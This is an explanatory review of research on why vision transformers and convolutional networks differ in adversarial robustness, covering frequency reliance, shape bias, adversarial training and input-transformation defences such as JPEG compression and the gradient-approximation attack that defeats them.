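In several early comparisons, vision transformers were harder to attack than convolutional networks. One proposed reason is that transformers rely less on high spatial frequencies because of how they combine information from different parts of an image.

### Attention as a low-pass operation

A vision transformer (ViT) cuts an image into square patches and converts each patch into a list of numbers. ViT-B/16, a common version, uses patches 16 pixels wide, so a 224-pixel image gives 14 × 14 = 196 patches. In each layer, an operation called attention replaces the numbers for a patch with a weighted average over all the patches:

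zⱼ = Σᵢ aᵢⱼ · vᵢ, with every aᵢⱼ positive and Σᵢ aᵢⱼ = 1

Here vᵢ is the content of patch i after a learned transformation, and zⱼ is the new content of patch j. The weight aᵢⱼ depends on how well patches i and j match, so it changes from image to image, whereas a convolution applies the same kernel to every image. A small fully connected block then processes each patch separately.

*How Do Vision Transformers Work?* (Park and Kim, 2022) describes attention as a low-pass filter and convolution as a high-pass filter. With equal weights, attention turns four patches with the values 3, 1, 3, 1 into 2, 2, 2, 2, as a low-pass filter would. Unlike attention, a convolution kernel can also have negative weights, so it can subtract neighbours from each other and strengthen fine patterns.

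Park and Kim checked this by taking Fourier transforms of a ViT's feature maps on ImageNet. Attention almost always weakened the highest frequencies relative to the lowest, with an exception in the early layers, where it strengthened them. The fully connected blocks strengthened them. Park and Kim also added random noise to images in one narrow frequency band at a time. The ViT was vulnerable to low-frequency noise and a ResNet to high-frequency noise.

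*Anti-Oversmoothing in Deep Vision Transformers via the Fourier Domain Analysis* (2022) argues on theoretical grounds that fully connected blocks and skip connections (which carry a layer's input forward unchanged) only slow the loss of high frequencies, because they amplify all frequencies by the same factor. Park and Kim's measurements suggest that the fully connected blocks do more than slow this loss.

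However, attention smooths out differences between patches, not the detail inside them. Stripes with 14 cycles across the image repeat every 16 pixels, so they look the same in every patch of ViT-B/16, and averaging the patches leaves the stripes intact. The same is true at 28, 56 and 112 cycles. A transformer could therefore depend on very fine detail even if attention were a perfect low-pass filter.

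### Filtered perturbations and filtered images

*On the Adversarial Robustness of Vision Transformers* (Shao, Shi et al., 2021) argues that transformers are more robust because they learn fewer high-frequency features. This raises the questions of which frequencies each kind of network uses, which kind is more robust to a given attack, and whether the difference in frequency use causes the difference in robustness.

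They attacked publicly available ImageNet networks, none of them adversarially trained, with 40 steps of PGD, then filtered the perturbations with a discrete cosine transform. The low-pass version kept the lowest 32 of 224 frequencies in each direction, up to about 16 cycles per image, and the high-pass version kept the highest 192. The table gives accuracy with an l-infinity budget of 0.003, or about 0.8/255.

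| Network | Unperturbed | Low-pass perturbation | High-pass perturbation | Full perturbation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S/16 | 77.6% | 68.1% | 60.7% | 24.6% |
| ViT-B/16 | 75.7% | 64.3% | 53.1% | 14.6% |
| ViT-L/16 | 79.2% | 64.1% | 62.3% | 23.4% |
| ViT-B/16 with ResNet features | 84.0% | 81.4% | 29.2% | 8.4% |
| T2T-ViT-24 | 82.2% | 79.2% | 31.1% | 12.3% |
| ConvNeXt-S | 82.7% | 79.0% | 24.4% | 8.1% |
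| ResNet50-32x4d | 77.6% | 66.3% | 17.1% | 3.2% |

The full-perturbation figure for ConvNeXt-S comes from the paper's main PGD results. Its frequency table lists 0.0% instead, which matches the result under AutoAttack.

ViT-B/16 and ResNet50-32x4d each lost about 11 points under the low-pass perturbation. Under the high-pass one, the ViT lost 23 points and the ResNet lost 61, so the difference between them is at high frequencies. High-frequency perturbations still hurt all three plain ViTs more than low-frequency ones did.

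For the plain ViTs, neither filtered version does nearly as much damage as the full perturbation. One reason may be that the two filters together leave out about a quarter of the frequencies, those that are coarse in one direction and fine in the other. As with other tests on finished perturbations, an attack aimed at low frequencies from the start could do more damage.

Two of the networks in the table are hybrids. One is a ViT that takes its patches from the feature maps of a ResNet-50, and the other is T2T-ViT, which repeatedly merges neighbouring patches before its transformer layers. Both are more accurate than the plain ViTs on unperturbed images but much more vulnerable to high-pass perturbations. Shao and colleagues suggest that the added parts learn edges and lines, which help with classification but are easy to disturb.

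Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001, adding ResNet features reduced ViT-B/16's accuracy from 39.8% to 27.7%. Swin-S, a transformer that confines attention to small windows, had an accuracy of 7.9%, below ResNet-18's 14.3%, so attention alone does not guarantee robustness. Swin-S had an accuracy of 40.0% under PGD, the attack used in the frequency test, so PGD missed many errors in at least some networks. With a budget of 0.01, or about 2.5/255, AutoAttack reduced every network's accuracy to 0.1% or less.

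Benz, Ham and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarial Robustness Comparison of Vision Transformer and MLP-Mixer to CNNs*, filtered the images instead of the perturbations. Accuracy fell faster for convolutional networks than for ViTs as they removed more high frequencies, but fell fastest for ViTs when they removed low frequencies. *What do Vision Transformers Learn?* (2022) also reports that convolutional networks depend more on high-frequency texture than ViTs do. Together with the noise test, these results are fairly consistent evidence that ordinary ViTs use lower frequencies than ordinary convolutional networks do.

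Benz and colleagues also attacked the networks with 20 steps of PGD. At 0.3/255, ViT-B/16 misclassified 63.6% of the attacked images and ResNet-50 misclassified 86.3%. At 0.1/255, a ViT-L/16 trained only on ImageNet seemed to do worse than ResNet-50, misclassifying 44.9% of images against 35.8%. But these figures include images that the networks already misclassified without an attack, 20.8% for the ViT and 7.0% for the ResNet. The attack itself added about 24 percentage points to the ViT's error rate and 29 to the ResNet's, so the ViT was still slightly more robust.

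### Attacks on phase and low frequencies

PGD may favour transformers in such comparisons if it mostly finds high-frequency perturbations. Kim and colleagues, who attacked amplitudes, phases and pixels separately, wanted to remove this bias. Their attack changes an image X with amplitudes M and phases φ into

X′ = F⁻¹( M · δ_amp · e^(i(φ + δ_phase)) ) + δ_pixel

and optimises one of the three changes at a time. It looks for a change that raises the classification loss while keeping the pixel error small.

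When the perturbations were large enough to succeed on most images, transformers were at least as robust as ResNets to pixel attacks but more vulnerable to amplitude and phase attacks. When the perturbations changed a typical pixel by less than about 1/255, the ViTs were about as robust as the ResNets to amplitude and phase attacks and more robust to pixel attacks. Shao and colleagues used a budget of 0.003, which is in this smaller range, so the two studies agree where they overlap.

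The phase attack was the strongest of the three against ViTs. A pixel attack could produce any image that the phase attack produces, with the same pixel error, so the pixel attack must have missed these solutions. One likely reason is that shifting a wave's phase by a given angle changes the image in proportion to the wave's amplitude. Equal steps in phase therefore change the image most at low frequencies, where photographs have their strongest waves. A search over phases would then find low-frequency weaknesses sooner than a search over pixels.

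The researchers also confined the phase attack to one frequency band. Against ViT-B, the attack was least effective when limited to high frequencies and most effective when it used all frequencies. Against ResNet-50, attacking only high frequencies worked better than attacking all of them, which again shows that the unrestricted search did not find the best perturbation.

A swap test suggests that ViTs also rely more on phase. When Kim and colleagues combined the phases of one image with the amplitudes of another, ViT-B predicted the class of the image that supplied the phases 33.9% of the time, compared with 2.0% for ResNet-50. Both networks predicted the class of the image that supplied the amplitudes less than 0.3% of the time.

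These patterns also depend on training. DeiT-S, a transformer trained partly to imitate a convolutional network's predictions, was most vulnerable to the pixel attack, like the ResNets. A version trained without this imitation was more vulnerable to the phase attack, like the other transformers.

Filtering tests by Chen and colleagues also suggest that attacks affect transformers at lower frequencies than convolutional networks. When only the lowest frequencies of CIFAR-10 images were kept, an attack did not change the accuracy of the convolutional networks but lowered that of ViT-B/16, Swin-B and DeiT-B by 10 to 20 points.

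This is compatible with the result that high-pass perturbations did more damage to ViTs than low-pass ones, although the two seem to conflict. A 32-pixel CIFAR-10 image has no more than 16 cycles in each direction, so all its detail falls within what Shao and colleagues call low-frequency. Chen and colleagues also used a budget of 8/255, about ten times the one in the table above. Both results show that filtering out high frequencies would leave transformers open to attack.

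### Comparisons with matched training

The transformers and convolutional networks in these comparisons differed in size, training data and training method. Bai, Mei and colleagues (2021), in *Are Transformers More Robust Than CNNs?*, compared DeiT-S with ResNet-50, which has a similar number of weights, and trained both for 100 epochs. Accuracy on unperturbed ImageNet images was 76.8% for DeiT-S and 76.9% for ResNet-50. Under AutoAttack with a budget of 0.001, accuracy fell to 22.1% for DeiT-S and 17.8% for ResNet-50. Shao and colleagues had found a much larger gap with the same attack and budget, with accuracies of 48.1% for ViT-S/16 and 13.2% for ResNet50-32x4d.

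The two studies differ mostly in their results for transformers. Shao and colleagues measured 43.1% for a version of DeiT-S that had learned from a convolutional network. That is about twice the figure for the DeiT-S trained by Bai and colleagues, who left out parts of its usual training and cut it from 300 epochs to 100. Shao and colleagues object to matching the training in this way because a common recipe may suit one kind of network better than the other. Either way, training can change a transformer's robustness by as much as the supposed advantage of its design.

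Bai and colleagues then trained both networks adversarially with perturbations of up to 4/255. Under AutoAttack, DeiT-S reached 35.5% accuracy and ResNet-50 reached 26.4%. Replacing ResNet-50's ReLUs with GELUs, the smoother functions that transformers use, raised its accuracy to 35.5% as well. The comparison was still not fully matched, because the networks used different optimisers and only DeiT-S was trained on strongly altered images. ResNet-50's training collapsed with the transformer's optimiser, and DeiT-S did much worse with the ResNet's training recipe.

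The researchers found a similar result for attacks that paste small textured patches onto an image. DeiT-S kept 47.7% accuracy under these attacks, while ResNet-50 kept only 19.7%. Training ResNet-50 with two of the image alterations used for DeiT-S raised its accuracy to 52.4%. The transformer's advantage on corrupted images and unusual photographs was harder to remove. The researchers attribute that advantage mainly to attention, so design can matter for corruptions even if it matters little for adversarial attacks.

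### Adversarially trained transformers and convolutional networks

Singh, Croce and Hein (2023), in *Revisiting Adversarial Training for ImageNet*, developed a stronger training scheme and applied it to ViTs and to ConvNeXt, a modern convolutional network. They also tested a convolutional stem, which uses a few convolutional layers instead of cutting the image directly into patches. They trained all networks against l-infinity attacks at 4/255. The table gives the networks' accuracy under AutoAttack, including l2 attacks and l1 attacks, which limit the sum of absolute pixel changes.

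| Network | Unperturbed | l-infinity, 4/255 | l2, budget 2 | l1, budget 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ViT-S | 69.2% | 44.0% | 37.5% | 15.1% |
| ViT-S with stem | 72.6% | 48.1% | 50.4% | 26.7% |
| ConvNeXt-T | 72.4% | 48.6% | 38.0% | 14.9% |
| ConvNeXt-T with stem | 72.7% | 49.5% | 48.4% | 24.5% |
| ViT-B with stem | 76.3% | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |
| ConvNeXt-B with stem | 75.9% | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |

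With the convolutional stem, ConvNeXt was slightly more robust to the type of attack used in training and the ViTs were more robust to the other two, so Singh and colleagues conclude that neither architecture is clearly better. The stem made ViT-S more robust to all three attacks. In larger ViTs trained for the same time with and without the stem, it improved robustness to l-infinity and l2 attacks but slightly reduced robustness to l1 attacks. Shao and colleagues, however, found that convolutional parts made their hybrids less robust to l-infinity attacks. Those hybrids had standard training, so convolution near the input may reduce robustness most when training does not discourage a network from using fragile detail.

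*A Guide to Robust Generalization* (2025) compares 40 pretrained networks after further adversarial training on six small datasets. It tests them on three types of adversarial attack, on common corruptions and on unaltered images. A convolutional network did best on every dataset, and large convolutional and hybrid networks beat large attention-based ones on average. The ranking may not hold for bigger models or larger datasets, because the largest network tested had about 90 million weights and the datasets were small.

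Results from November 2026 for larger networks are nearly equal. Reznik, Sipper and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization*, confirmed AutoAttack results at 4/255 for four adversarially trained ImageNet networks. The original figures came from the benchmark in *A Comprehensive Study on Robustness of Image Classification Models* (2023).

| Network | Type | Weights | Unperturbed | AutoAttack |
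|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | Convolutional | 44.5 million | 71.0% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | Transformer | 86.6 million | 74.7% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | Convolutional | 197.8 million | 78.8% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | Transformer | 196.5 million | 79.7% | 62.3% |

The two largest networks are almost the same size and differ by 2.2 points, or 22 of the 1,000 test images. ResNet-101 scores far lower, but it is the smallest and had a shorter training schedule. Among adversarially trained networks, size and training therefore seem to matter more than the choice between convolution and attention.

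Reznik and colleagues also generated 1,008 images on which two of these networks confidently disagreed and asked 60 people to choose between the two answers. Each network's answers matched people's 48.6% to 51.3% of the time on the images made with it, which is about chance, while the majority answer of the other participants matched a person's answer at least 85% of the time. The two transformers did no better than the two convolutional networks, so the transformers' robustness doesn't seem to come from classifying images as people do.

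### Frequency and other explanations

The evidence that frequency use explains the early robustness gap is mostly correlational. Shao and colleagues found that networks that withstood high-pass perturbations better were also more robust in general. But the high-pass perturbation is a large part of the full one, so a network that withstands the full perturbation will usually withstand its high-frequency part too. The correlation would exist even if frequency use had no causal role.

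Filtering ordinary images is a more independent measure of frequency reliance, and one network tested this way, MLP-Mixer, does not fit the explanation. It divides an image into patches as a ViT does but combines them with fixed learned weights instead of attention. Benz and colleagues found that its accuracy on filtered images followed the pattern of convolutional networks and did not show the ViT's preference for low frequencies. Yet under PGD at 0.3/255, Mixer-B/16 was about as robust as the ViT, with errors on 63.4% of images, compared with 63.6% for ViT-B/16 and 86.3% for ResNet-50.

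Training can also change the robustness of a given architecture. Shao and colleagues tested a ViT-B/16 trained with sharpness-aware minimisation, which looks for weights that keep the loss low even when they change slightly. Its accuracy under AutoAttack at a perturbation radius of 0.001 was 59.8%, compared with 39.8% for the ordinary ViT-B/16. The two models also had different training data, so sharpness-aware minimisation may not account for the whole gain.

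Shift invariance may also help explain why convolutional networks are less robust than ViTs. Benz and colleagues trained three small networks to distinguish a vertical stripe from a horizontal one. The smallest perturbation that fooled the convolutional network had an l2 norm of 12.6, compared with 25.1 for a fully connected network and 27.8 for a ViT. The perturbation against the convolutional network repeated the wrong stripe across the whole picture, while the one against the fully connected network mainly added a single stripe in the centre. A convolutional network recognises a stripe anywhere, so an attacker can add evidence for the wrong class in many places at once. The experiment used only two training images, so it illustrates the effect of shift invariance but does not measure how much it matters on photographs.

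Kim and colleagues suggest that a transformer's robustness also depends on how its internal features change as an image is perturbed. They moved images in a straight line towards their attacked versions and tracked these features. In ViT-B and Swin-B, the features changed direction sharply along the way under pixel attacks but moved more steadily under phase attacks. Sharp turns make a gradient less useful for choosing the next step of an attack, which could explain why pixel attacks on transformers fail more often.

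The networks that Bai and colleagues trained provide a cleaner test of the frequency explanation, because DeiT-S and the ResNet-50 with GELUs were equally robust. However, Bai and colleagues did not measure which frequencies the two networks used. If DeiT-S still relied on lower frequencies, this gave it no overall advantage under AutoAttack. If adversarial training removed the difference in frequency use, the result is compatible with the frequency explanation but does not confirm it.

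## How adversarial training changes frequency and shape reliance

Adversarial training makes both convolutional networks and transformers much harder to fool. According to the frequency and texture explanations, it does so by making them rely less on fine detail and surface texture. Researchers have tested whether this reliance falls by giving adversarially trained and standard networks the same altered images.

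### Shape and texture

Zhang and Zhu (2019), in *Interpreting Adversarially Trained Convolutional Neural Networks*, trained 11 ResNet-18 networks on each of three datasets. Nine were adversarially trained with various attacks and budgets, and one had standard training. The eleventh also had standard training but was deliberately underfitted, and its accuracy on ordinary images was about as low as that of the adversarially trained networks. Including this network helps separate the effects of adversarial training from those of low accuracy.

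They first averaged the gradient over 100 noisy copies of an image to make saliency maps, which show how strongly each pixel affects a network's answer. Judged by eye, the maps of adversarially trained networks followed the contours of objects, while those of standard networks were more scattered.

They then altered the test images in three ways. Style transfer replaced the texture, shuffling square pieces broke up the shape, and "saturation" pushed pixel values towards 0 or 1. Saturation turns a pixel value v between 0 and 1 into

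½ + ½ · sign(2v − 1) · |2v − 1|^(2/p)

With p = 2 the image stays the same. With p = 8 a value of 0.6 becomes 0.83, and with p = 1,024 it becomes 0.998, which leaves mostly outlines and flat areas. The table shows results for Caltech-256, a set of photographs in 257 categories. The percentages in the last three columns are out of the images that each network classified correctly before the alteration.

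| Training | Unaltered | PGD, 8/255 | Stylised | Saturated (p = 1,024) | Shuffled, 4 by 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 83.3% | 0% | 16.8% | 20.0% | 51.5% |
| Standard, underfitted | 69.0% | 0% | 9.8% | 23.1% | 33.4% |
| Adversarial, 1/255 | 79.1% | 1.7% | 22.1% | 34.8% | 35.0% |
| Adversarial, 4/255 | 72.2% | 20.1% | 21.1% | 45.5% | 26.5% |
| Adversarial, 8/255 | 66.4% | 31.2% | 19.8% | 51.9% | 20.1% |

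All three tests suggest that adversarial training makes networks rely more on shape. However, the underfitted network showed more than half of the same loss on shuffled images, so much of that loss may just come with lower accuracy. The gain on stylised images was also largest for the weakest adversarial training, which gave almost no robustness to attacks at 8/255. A network can therefore become less dependent on texture without becoming robust to such attacks.

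Chen, Agarwal and Nguyen (2020), in *The shape and simplicity biases of adversarially robust ImageNet-trained CNNs*, found a similar change on ImageNet. They compared three standard networks with versions adversarially trained at an l2 budget of 3. They measured shape bias on the usual cue-conflict images. The other columns give accuracy on altered photographs whose originals both versions of a network had classified correctly.

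| Network and training | Shape bias | Shuffled | Stylised | Black and white | Silhouettes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlexNet, standard | 26.4% | 34.6% | 6.3% | 20.1% | 7.7% |
| AlexNet, adversarial | 65.3% | 16.9% | 9.1% | 35.3% | 9.3% |
| GoogLeNet, standard | 25.1% | 49.7% | 13.7% | 43.5% | 10.2% |
| GoogLeNet, adversarial | 65.6% | 31.2% | 12.5% | 44.6% | 24.1% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 22.2% | 58.0% | 10.7% | 17.0% | 4.0% |
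| ResNet-50, adversarial | 70.4% | 34.5% | 15.6% | 53.9% | 22.3% |

The rise in shape bias reflects more shape answers, not just fewer texture answers. Each network chose the shape's or the texture's class for 669 to 877 of the 1,200 images, so ResNet-50 must have given at most about 195 shape answers after standard training and at least about 470 after adversarial training. The paper states that adversarial training helped on every kind of textureless image, but GoogLeNet did slightly worse on stylised ones.

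A stronger shape bias doesn't necessarily make a network behave like a person in other ways. *An Extended Study of Human-like Behavior under Adversarial Training* (2023) discusses a benchmark that measures accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of image and agreement with the answers of 4 to 10 people per dataset. The highest-scoring models at the time were transformers, CLIP and large convolutional networks, all pretrained on massive datasets, which suggests that large-scale pretraining matters a great deal for human-like answers. Reznik and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks agreed with people only at chance level, which shows that a network can be robust without classifying images as people do.

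### Simpler filters and units

Chen and colleagues also measured the smoothness of the networks' filters by total variation, the sum of the differences between neighbouring weights. Adversarial training reduced the average from 110.2 to 63.6 in AlexNet and from 36.5 to 22.8 in GoogLeNet, but raised it slightly in ResNet-50, from 18.4 to 20.0. When they added noise to an image, the first-layer feature maps of the standard AlexNet became rougher, while those of the adversarially trained one hardly changed.

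They suggest that smooth filters protect a network by blocking pixel noise. This fits AlexNet, whose accuracy on images with Gaussian noise rose from 10.8% to 56.0%. But smooth filters alone evidently don't guarantee robustness to noise, since GoogLeNet's filters also became smoother and its accuracy on the same corruption fell from 56.4% to 26.6%. ResNet-50's accuracy also fell, from 45.7% to 33.6%.

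To find out what individual units detect, the researchers compared each unit's activity with image regions that people had labelled with about 1,400 concepts, from "dog" to "striped". Adversarial training gave GoogLeNet 102% more colour detectors and 34% more texture detectors, but 20% fewer object detectors and 26% fewer detectors of object parts. The increase in texture detectors is compatible with the network's shape bias, because a unit that responds to stripes can also help to find an outline.

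Researchers switched off one AlexNet unit at a time and counted how many cue-conflict answers changed. Texture units mattered almost twice as much for texture answers as for shape answers in the standard network, but about equally for both in the adversarially trained one. The adversarially trained network's greater reliance on shape therefore seems to come from how it combines simple features, not from units dedicated to shape.

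### From high to low frequencies

Maiya and colleagues argue that the effect of adversarial training on frequency reliance depends on the dataset, and that the usual claim of a shift from high to low frequencies generalises too much from CIFAR-10. In their single-frequency attacks, only the CIFAR-10 network with standard training was most vulnerable at high frequencies. Adversarial training reversed that network's order of vulnerability, making low-frequency attacks the most effective. On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, it made the networks more robust at every frequency but left the order much the same.

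The networks' gradients similarly moved from high to low frequencies on CIFAR-10, but only became more concentrated at low to middle frequencies on the other two datasets. The researchers also removed one frequency at a time from the images and measured the change in the network's score for a class. In this test, low frequencies again mattered most on ImageNet and TinyImageNet, even before adversarial training.

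Other results suggest that a smaller shift still occurs on larger images. In gradient measurements by Krishnamachari and colleagues, adversarial training moved the peak on ImageNet from middle to low frequencies. *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* compares the spectra of PGD perturbations against transformers. The standard ImageNet network depended less on high frequencies than the standard CIFAR-10 network, but more on middle frequencies than the adversarially trained ImageNet network. A shift from middle to low frequencies would fit all three sets of results.

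Filtering tests give less consistent results. Zhang and Zhu found that adversarial training raised accuracy on low-pass Caltech-256 images from 15.8% to 71.1% and lowered it on high-pass ones from 16.5% to 3.6%. But when Krishnamachari and colleagues kept only the frequencies within a radius of 20 in images from 25 ImageNet classes, standard and adversarially trained networks had almost the same accuracy, 54.2% and 54.3%. The strength of the training may explain part of this difference. Krishnamachari and colleagues used an l2 budget of 3 for these images, while Zhang and Zhu used l-infinity budgets of up to 8/255, the largest of which allows a perturbation with an l2 length of about 12. The filters may also have differed in severity.

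### Adversarial training on one frequency at a time

Maiya and colleagues also restricted the attacks used in adversarial training. For each dataset, they trained a separate network on perturbations at each of the 64 cosine frequencies, then attacked every network at every frequency.

Networks resisted attacks well at the frequencies they were trained on, including low frequencies. This doesn't contradict the fog-noise experiment of Yin and colleagues, who trained on random noise and tested on fog, because resisting a low-frequency attack is a different task from recognising objects in fog.

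Training on middle- or high-frequency attacks protected against a wider range of attacks than training on low-frequency ones. Leakage from the sign step doesn't obviously explain this, because it works in both directions. In a row of eight pixels, the sign step moves about 15% of a three-cycle wave's energy to one cycle, and the same share of a one-cycle wave's energy to three cycles. The result fits poorly with the view that a network becomes robust mainly by learning to ignore high frequencies, because training on high-frequency attacks also helped at other frequencies.

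Breadth of protection isn't the same as robustness to an unrestricted attack, however. In another experiment, the researchers mixed low- and high-frequency perturbations in training:

δ = λ · α · sign(∇L_low) + (1 − λ) · α · sign(∇L_high)

Here ∇L_low and ∇L_high are the parts of the gradient in the lower and upper halves of the 64 frequencies, α is the step size, and λ sets the weight of the low frequencies. They trained ten networks per dataset with different values of λ.

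On ImageNet and TinyImageNet, putting more weight on low frequencies generally increased robust accuracy and reduced accuracy on unperturbed images. On ImageNet, though, robust accuracy fell steeply at λ = 0.9, perhaps because the network had too little training on middle frequencies. On CIFAR-10, robust accuracy rose at first and then fell steeply as the weight on low frequencies increased, which is consistent with that dataset's greater vulnerability to high-frequency attacks. The best training perturbations seem to be at the frequencies where attacks would otherwise do the most damage.

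### Accuracy on ordinary, foggy and low-contrast images

In Chen and colleagues' ImageNet experiments, adversarial training lowered accuracy on unperturbed images from 56.5% to 39.8% for AlexNet, from 69.8% to 43.6% for GoogLeNet and from 76.1% to 57.9% for ResNet-50. Newer methods have greatly reduced this loss on CIFAR-10. The best CIFAR-10 network in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models*, trained partly on 50 million synthetic images, correctly classifies 95.1% of unperturbed images and 72.0% under AutoAttack at 8/255. On ImageNet, the paper's best transformer reaches 76.9% on unperturbed images and 55.5% under attack at 4/255.

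The losses on fog and lowered contrast were much larger. The table shows accuracy on corrupted images that both versions of a network classified correctly before corruption.

| Network and training | Fog | Lowered contrast | Pixelation | JPEG compression |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, standard | 65.2% | 79.0% | 82.7% | 80.7% |
| GoogLeNet, adversarial | 12.0% | 22.3% | 81.0% | 83.9% |
| ResNet-50, standard | 64.5% | 61.5% | 71.1% | 82.7% |
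| ResNet-50, adversarial | 3.7% | 3.4% | 83.8% | 86.6% |

Krishnamachari and colleagues found the same weakness on their 25 ImageNet classes. Adversarial training reduced accuracy from 44.6% to 13.7% on images with fog and from 40.9% to 18.5% on images with lowered contrast.

Besides reliance on coarse variation, edge strength may contribute to these losses. An attacker with a budget of 8/255 can erase edges weaker than 16/255, so adversarial training penalizes reliance on faint edges. Reducing the contrast to a fifth turns an edge with a difference of 60/255 into one of 12/255, which is weak enough to erase. A tendency to ignore faint edges would also help explain why adversarially trained networks did so well on saturated images, in which most of the remaining edges are very strong.

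### Low-frequency reliance and wider channels

Using critical-band masking, Subramanian and colleagues found that adversarially trained networks had wider frequency channels than other networks. This does not necessarily contradict the evidence that adversarially trained networks rely on low frequencies, because the two kinds of test measure different things. The gradient measure compares a network's sensitivity at different frequencies, while channel width depends on the number of bands in which noise is strong enough to make the network fail.

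Suppose that network A's accuracy drops to 50% when noise has a standard deviation of 0.20 in a coarse band or 0.04 in a fine band. For network B, the corresponding values are 0.03 and 0.12. The strongest noise in the masking experiment had a standard deviation of 0.16, which would push A's accuracy below 50% only in the fine band, but B's in both. B therefore has the wider channel, even though it is four times as sensitive to coarse noise as to fine noise.

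The disturbances also differ greatly in size. On a 224×224 image with three colour channels, the noise has an l2 length of about 7.8 at its weakest (a standard deviation of 0.02) and about 62 at its strongest, while the largest budget in the networks' adversarial training was 5. PGD searches for the most harmful direction close to the original image. The noise has no particular direction but takes the image far outside the range on which the network trained, so a network can resist PGD and still fail under the noise.

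A shift towards low frequencies could even widen a channel. The lowest band in the experiment, centred at 1.75 cycles per image, contains only about 14 frequencies, while the band at 28 cycles contains about 3,700, so noise of a given strength is much more concentrated in the lowest band. The linear model predicts that if a network's gradient had equal energy in both bands, noise in the lowest band would typically change the loss about 16 times as much as noise in the 28-cycle band. A network that becomes more sensitive to low frequencies might therefore start to fail when noise is added in bands that hardly affected it before.

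Low contrast may also contribute. The masking experiment used pictures at 20% contrast, which adversarially trained networks classify poorly. If the networks were already close to failing, weak noise in almost any frequency band could have been enough to cause errors. Repeating the experiment at full contrast would test this.

### Frequency preference as part of adversarial training

If robust networks favour low frequencies, strengthening that preference might make them more robust still. Bu, Huang and Cui (2023), in *Towards Building More Robust Models with Frequency Bias*, added a module that changes the balance of frequencies in a network's feature maps:

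output = α · x_low + (1 − α) · (x − x_low)

Here x is a feature map and x_low is a smoothed copy. The network learns a separate α for each channel, between 0.5 and 1, so low frequencies always get at least as much weight as high ones. The method filters the feature maps instead of the image because filtering the image permanently removes detail the network could use.

With ordinary adversarial training on CIFAR-10, the module raised a ResNet-18's accuracy under AutoAttack from 47.4% to 49.3% but reduced its accuracy on unperturbed images from 85.1% to 82.9%. For a larger network, AutoAttack accuracy rose only from 51.4% to 51.9%. Lowering the smoothing filter's cut-off to a quarter of its initial value, which left less detail in x_low, raised the ResNet-18's AutoAttack accuracy from 49.1% to 50.1% but reduced its accuracy on unperturbed images from 82.6% to 80.3%.

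Favouring low frequencies may not explain all of the module's benefit. When Bu and colleagues fixed α at 0.9, accuracy under PGD was 54.2%. At 0.1, which gives high frequencies nine times the weight of low ones, it was 53.2%. Without the module, it was 50.2% or 52.5%, depending on the training loss. Later layers can also rescale the module's output, so α only roughly indicates which frequencies the whole network uses.

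Other researchers have shifted the balance between low and high frequencies in both directions. Yan, Yin and colleagues (2022), in *Wavelet Regularization Benefits Adversarial Training*, treat adversarial vulnerability as a high-frequency phenomenon and add a pooling step based on wavelets, which split a signal into coarse and fine parts. *Mitigating Low-Frequency Bias* (2024) argues that adversarial training already neglects useful high-frequency information, and proposes a module that recovers it to improve robustness. If both approaches help, a stronger preference for low frequencies can't be the only way to improve robustness.

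The method in *Expanding the Role of Diffusion Models for Robust Classifier Training* doesn't set a frequency preference directly. Diffusion models generate images by learning to remove noise, and earlier work used them mainly to supply extra training pictures. Here the classifier also learns to make its features for an attacked image resemble a diffusion model's features for the original with a little noise added:

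total loss = adversarial training loss − λ · similarity of the two sets of features

The main experiments used a strength λ of 1.2. For a ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet, the change raised accuracy on unperturbed images from 74.4% to 76.3% and AutoAttack accuracy at 4/255 from 54.3% to 56.4%.

The researchers chose diffusion features partly because of their frequency behaviour. They trained a simple classifier on the features of an unaltered diffusion model. On CIFAR-10, PGD perturbations against this classifier had little high-frequency content, much like those against an adversarially trained network. But the classifier withstood only small perturbations and was far less robust to larger ones than the adversarially trained network. Perturbations against a classifier can therefore be mostly low-frequency even when the classifier is not strongly robust.

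The new loss also made the gradient of an adversarially trained CIFAR-10 network smaller overall, especially at low frequencies, where it had been strongest. The additional robustness thus came with less sensitivity to coarse changes, rather than a further shift towards them. When the diffusion features were replaced with features from an ordinary classifier trained on noisy images, sensitivity to middle and high frequencies rose. AutoAttack accuracy at 8/255 was 62.6% with the classifier features, 64.1% with the diffusion features and 63.4% with neither.

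## Whether changing frequency reliance makes a network robust

To test whether a shift towards relying on low frequencies itself protects a network, researchers have induced the shift without adversarial training and then attacked the network.

### Filtering the image first

The simplest method is to remove fine detail from every image before the network processes it, and early results looked promising. Guo, Rana and colleagues (2017), in *Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations*, tested JPEG compression and several other transformations as defences for ImageNet networks. Their best defence stopped 60% of strong attacks by someone who knew the network but not the defence. *The Effects of JPEG and JPEG2000 Compression on Attacks using Adversarial Examples* (2018) reports that both kinds of compression raised accuracy under the one-step attack and its repeated version. JPEG2000,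 which uses wavelets, did better, especially at high compression.

JPEG also hinders attackers who know about it, because it rounds. If it rounds a coefficient to the nearest multiple of 10, every value between 15 and 25 becomes 20, so a tiny change to the image usually has no effect on the output. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere and gives PGD no direction in which to change the image. Guo, Rana and colleagues thought that this property and the randomness in some of their transformations made their defences hard to get around.

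But the network can still be vulnerable when the gradient is zero. Rounding can also amplify a perturbation. If the coefficient is 24, raising it by 2 changes the rounded value from 20 to 30. An attacker can exploit this by finding the right direction without the gradient.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, supplied one. Their attack uses the fact that a compressed image looks much like the original:

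1. Compress the current image and run the network on the result.
2. Compute the gradient of the loss with respect to the compressed image.
3. Apply that gradient to the uncompressed image, as if compression had changed nothing.

If g is the compression and L the loss, the attack replaces the useless gradient of L(g(x)) with the gradient of L evaluated at g(x). This direction is slightly wrong at each step, but the errors matter little over many steps. For defences that transform the image at random, the attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.

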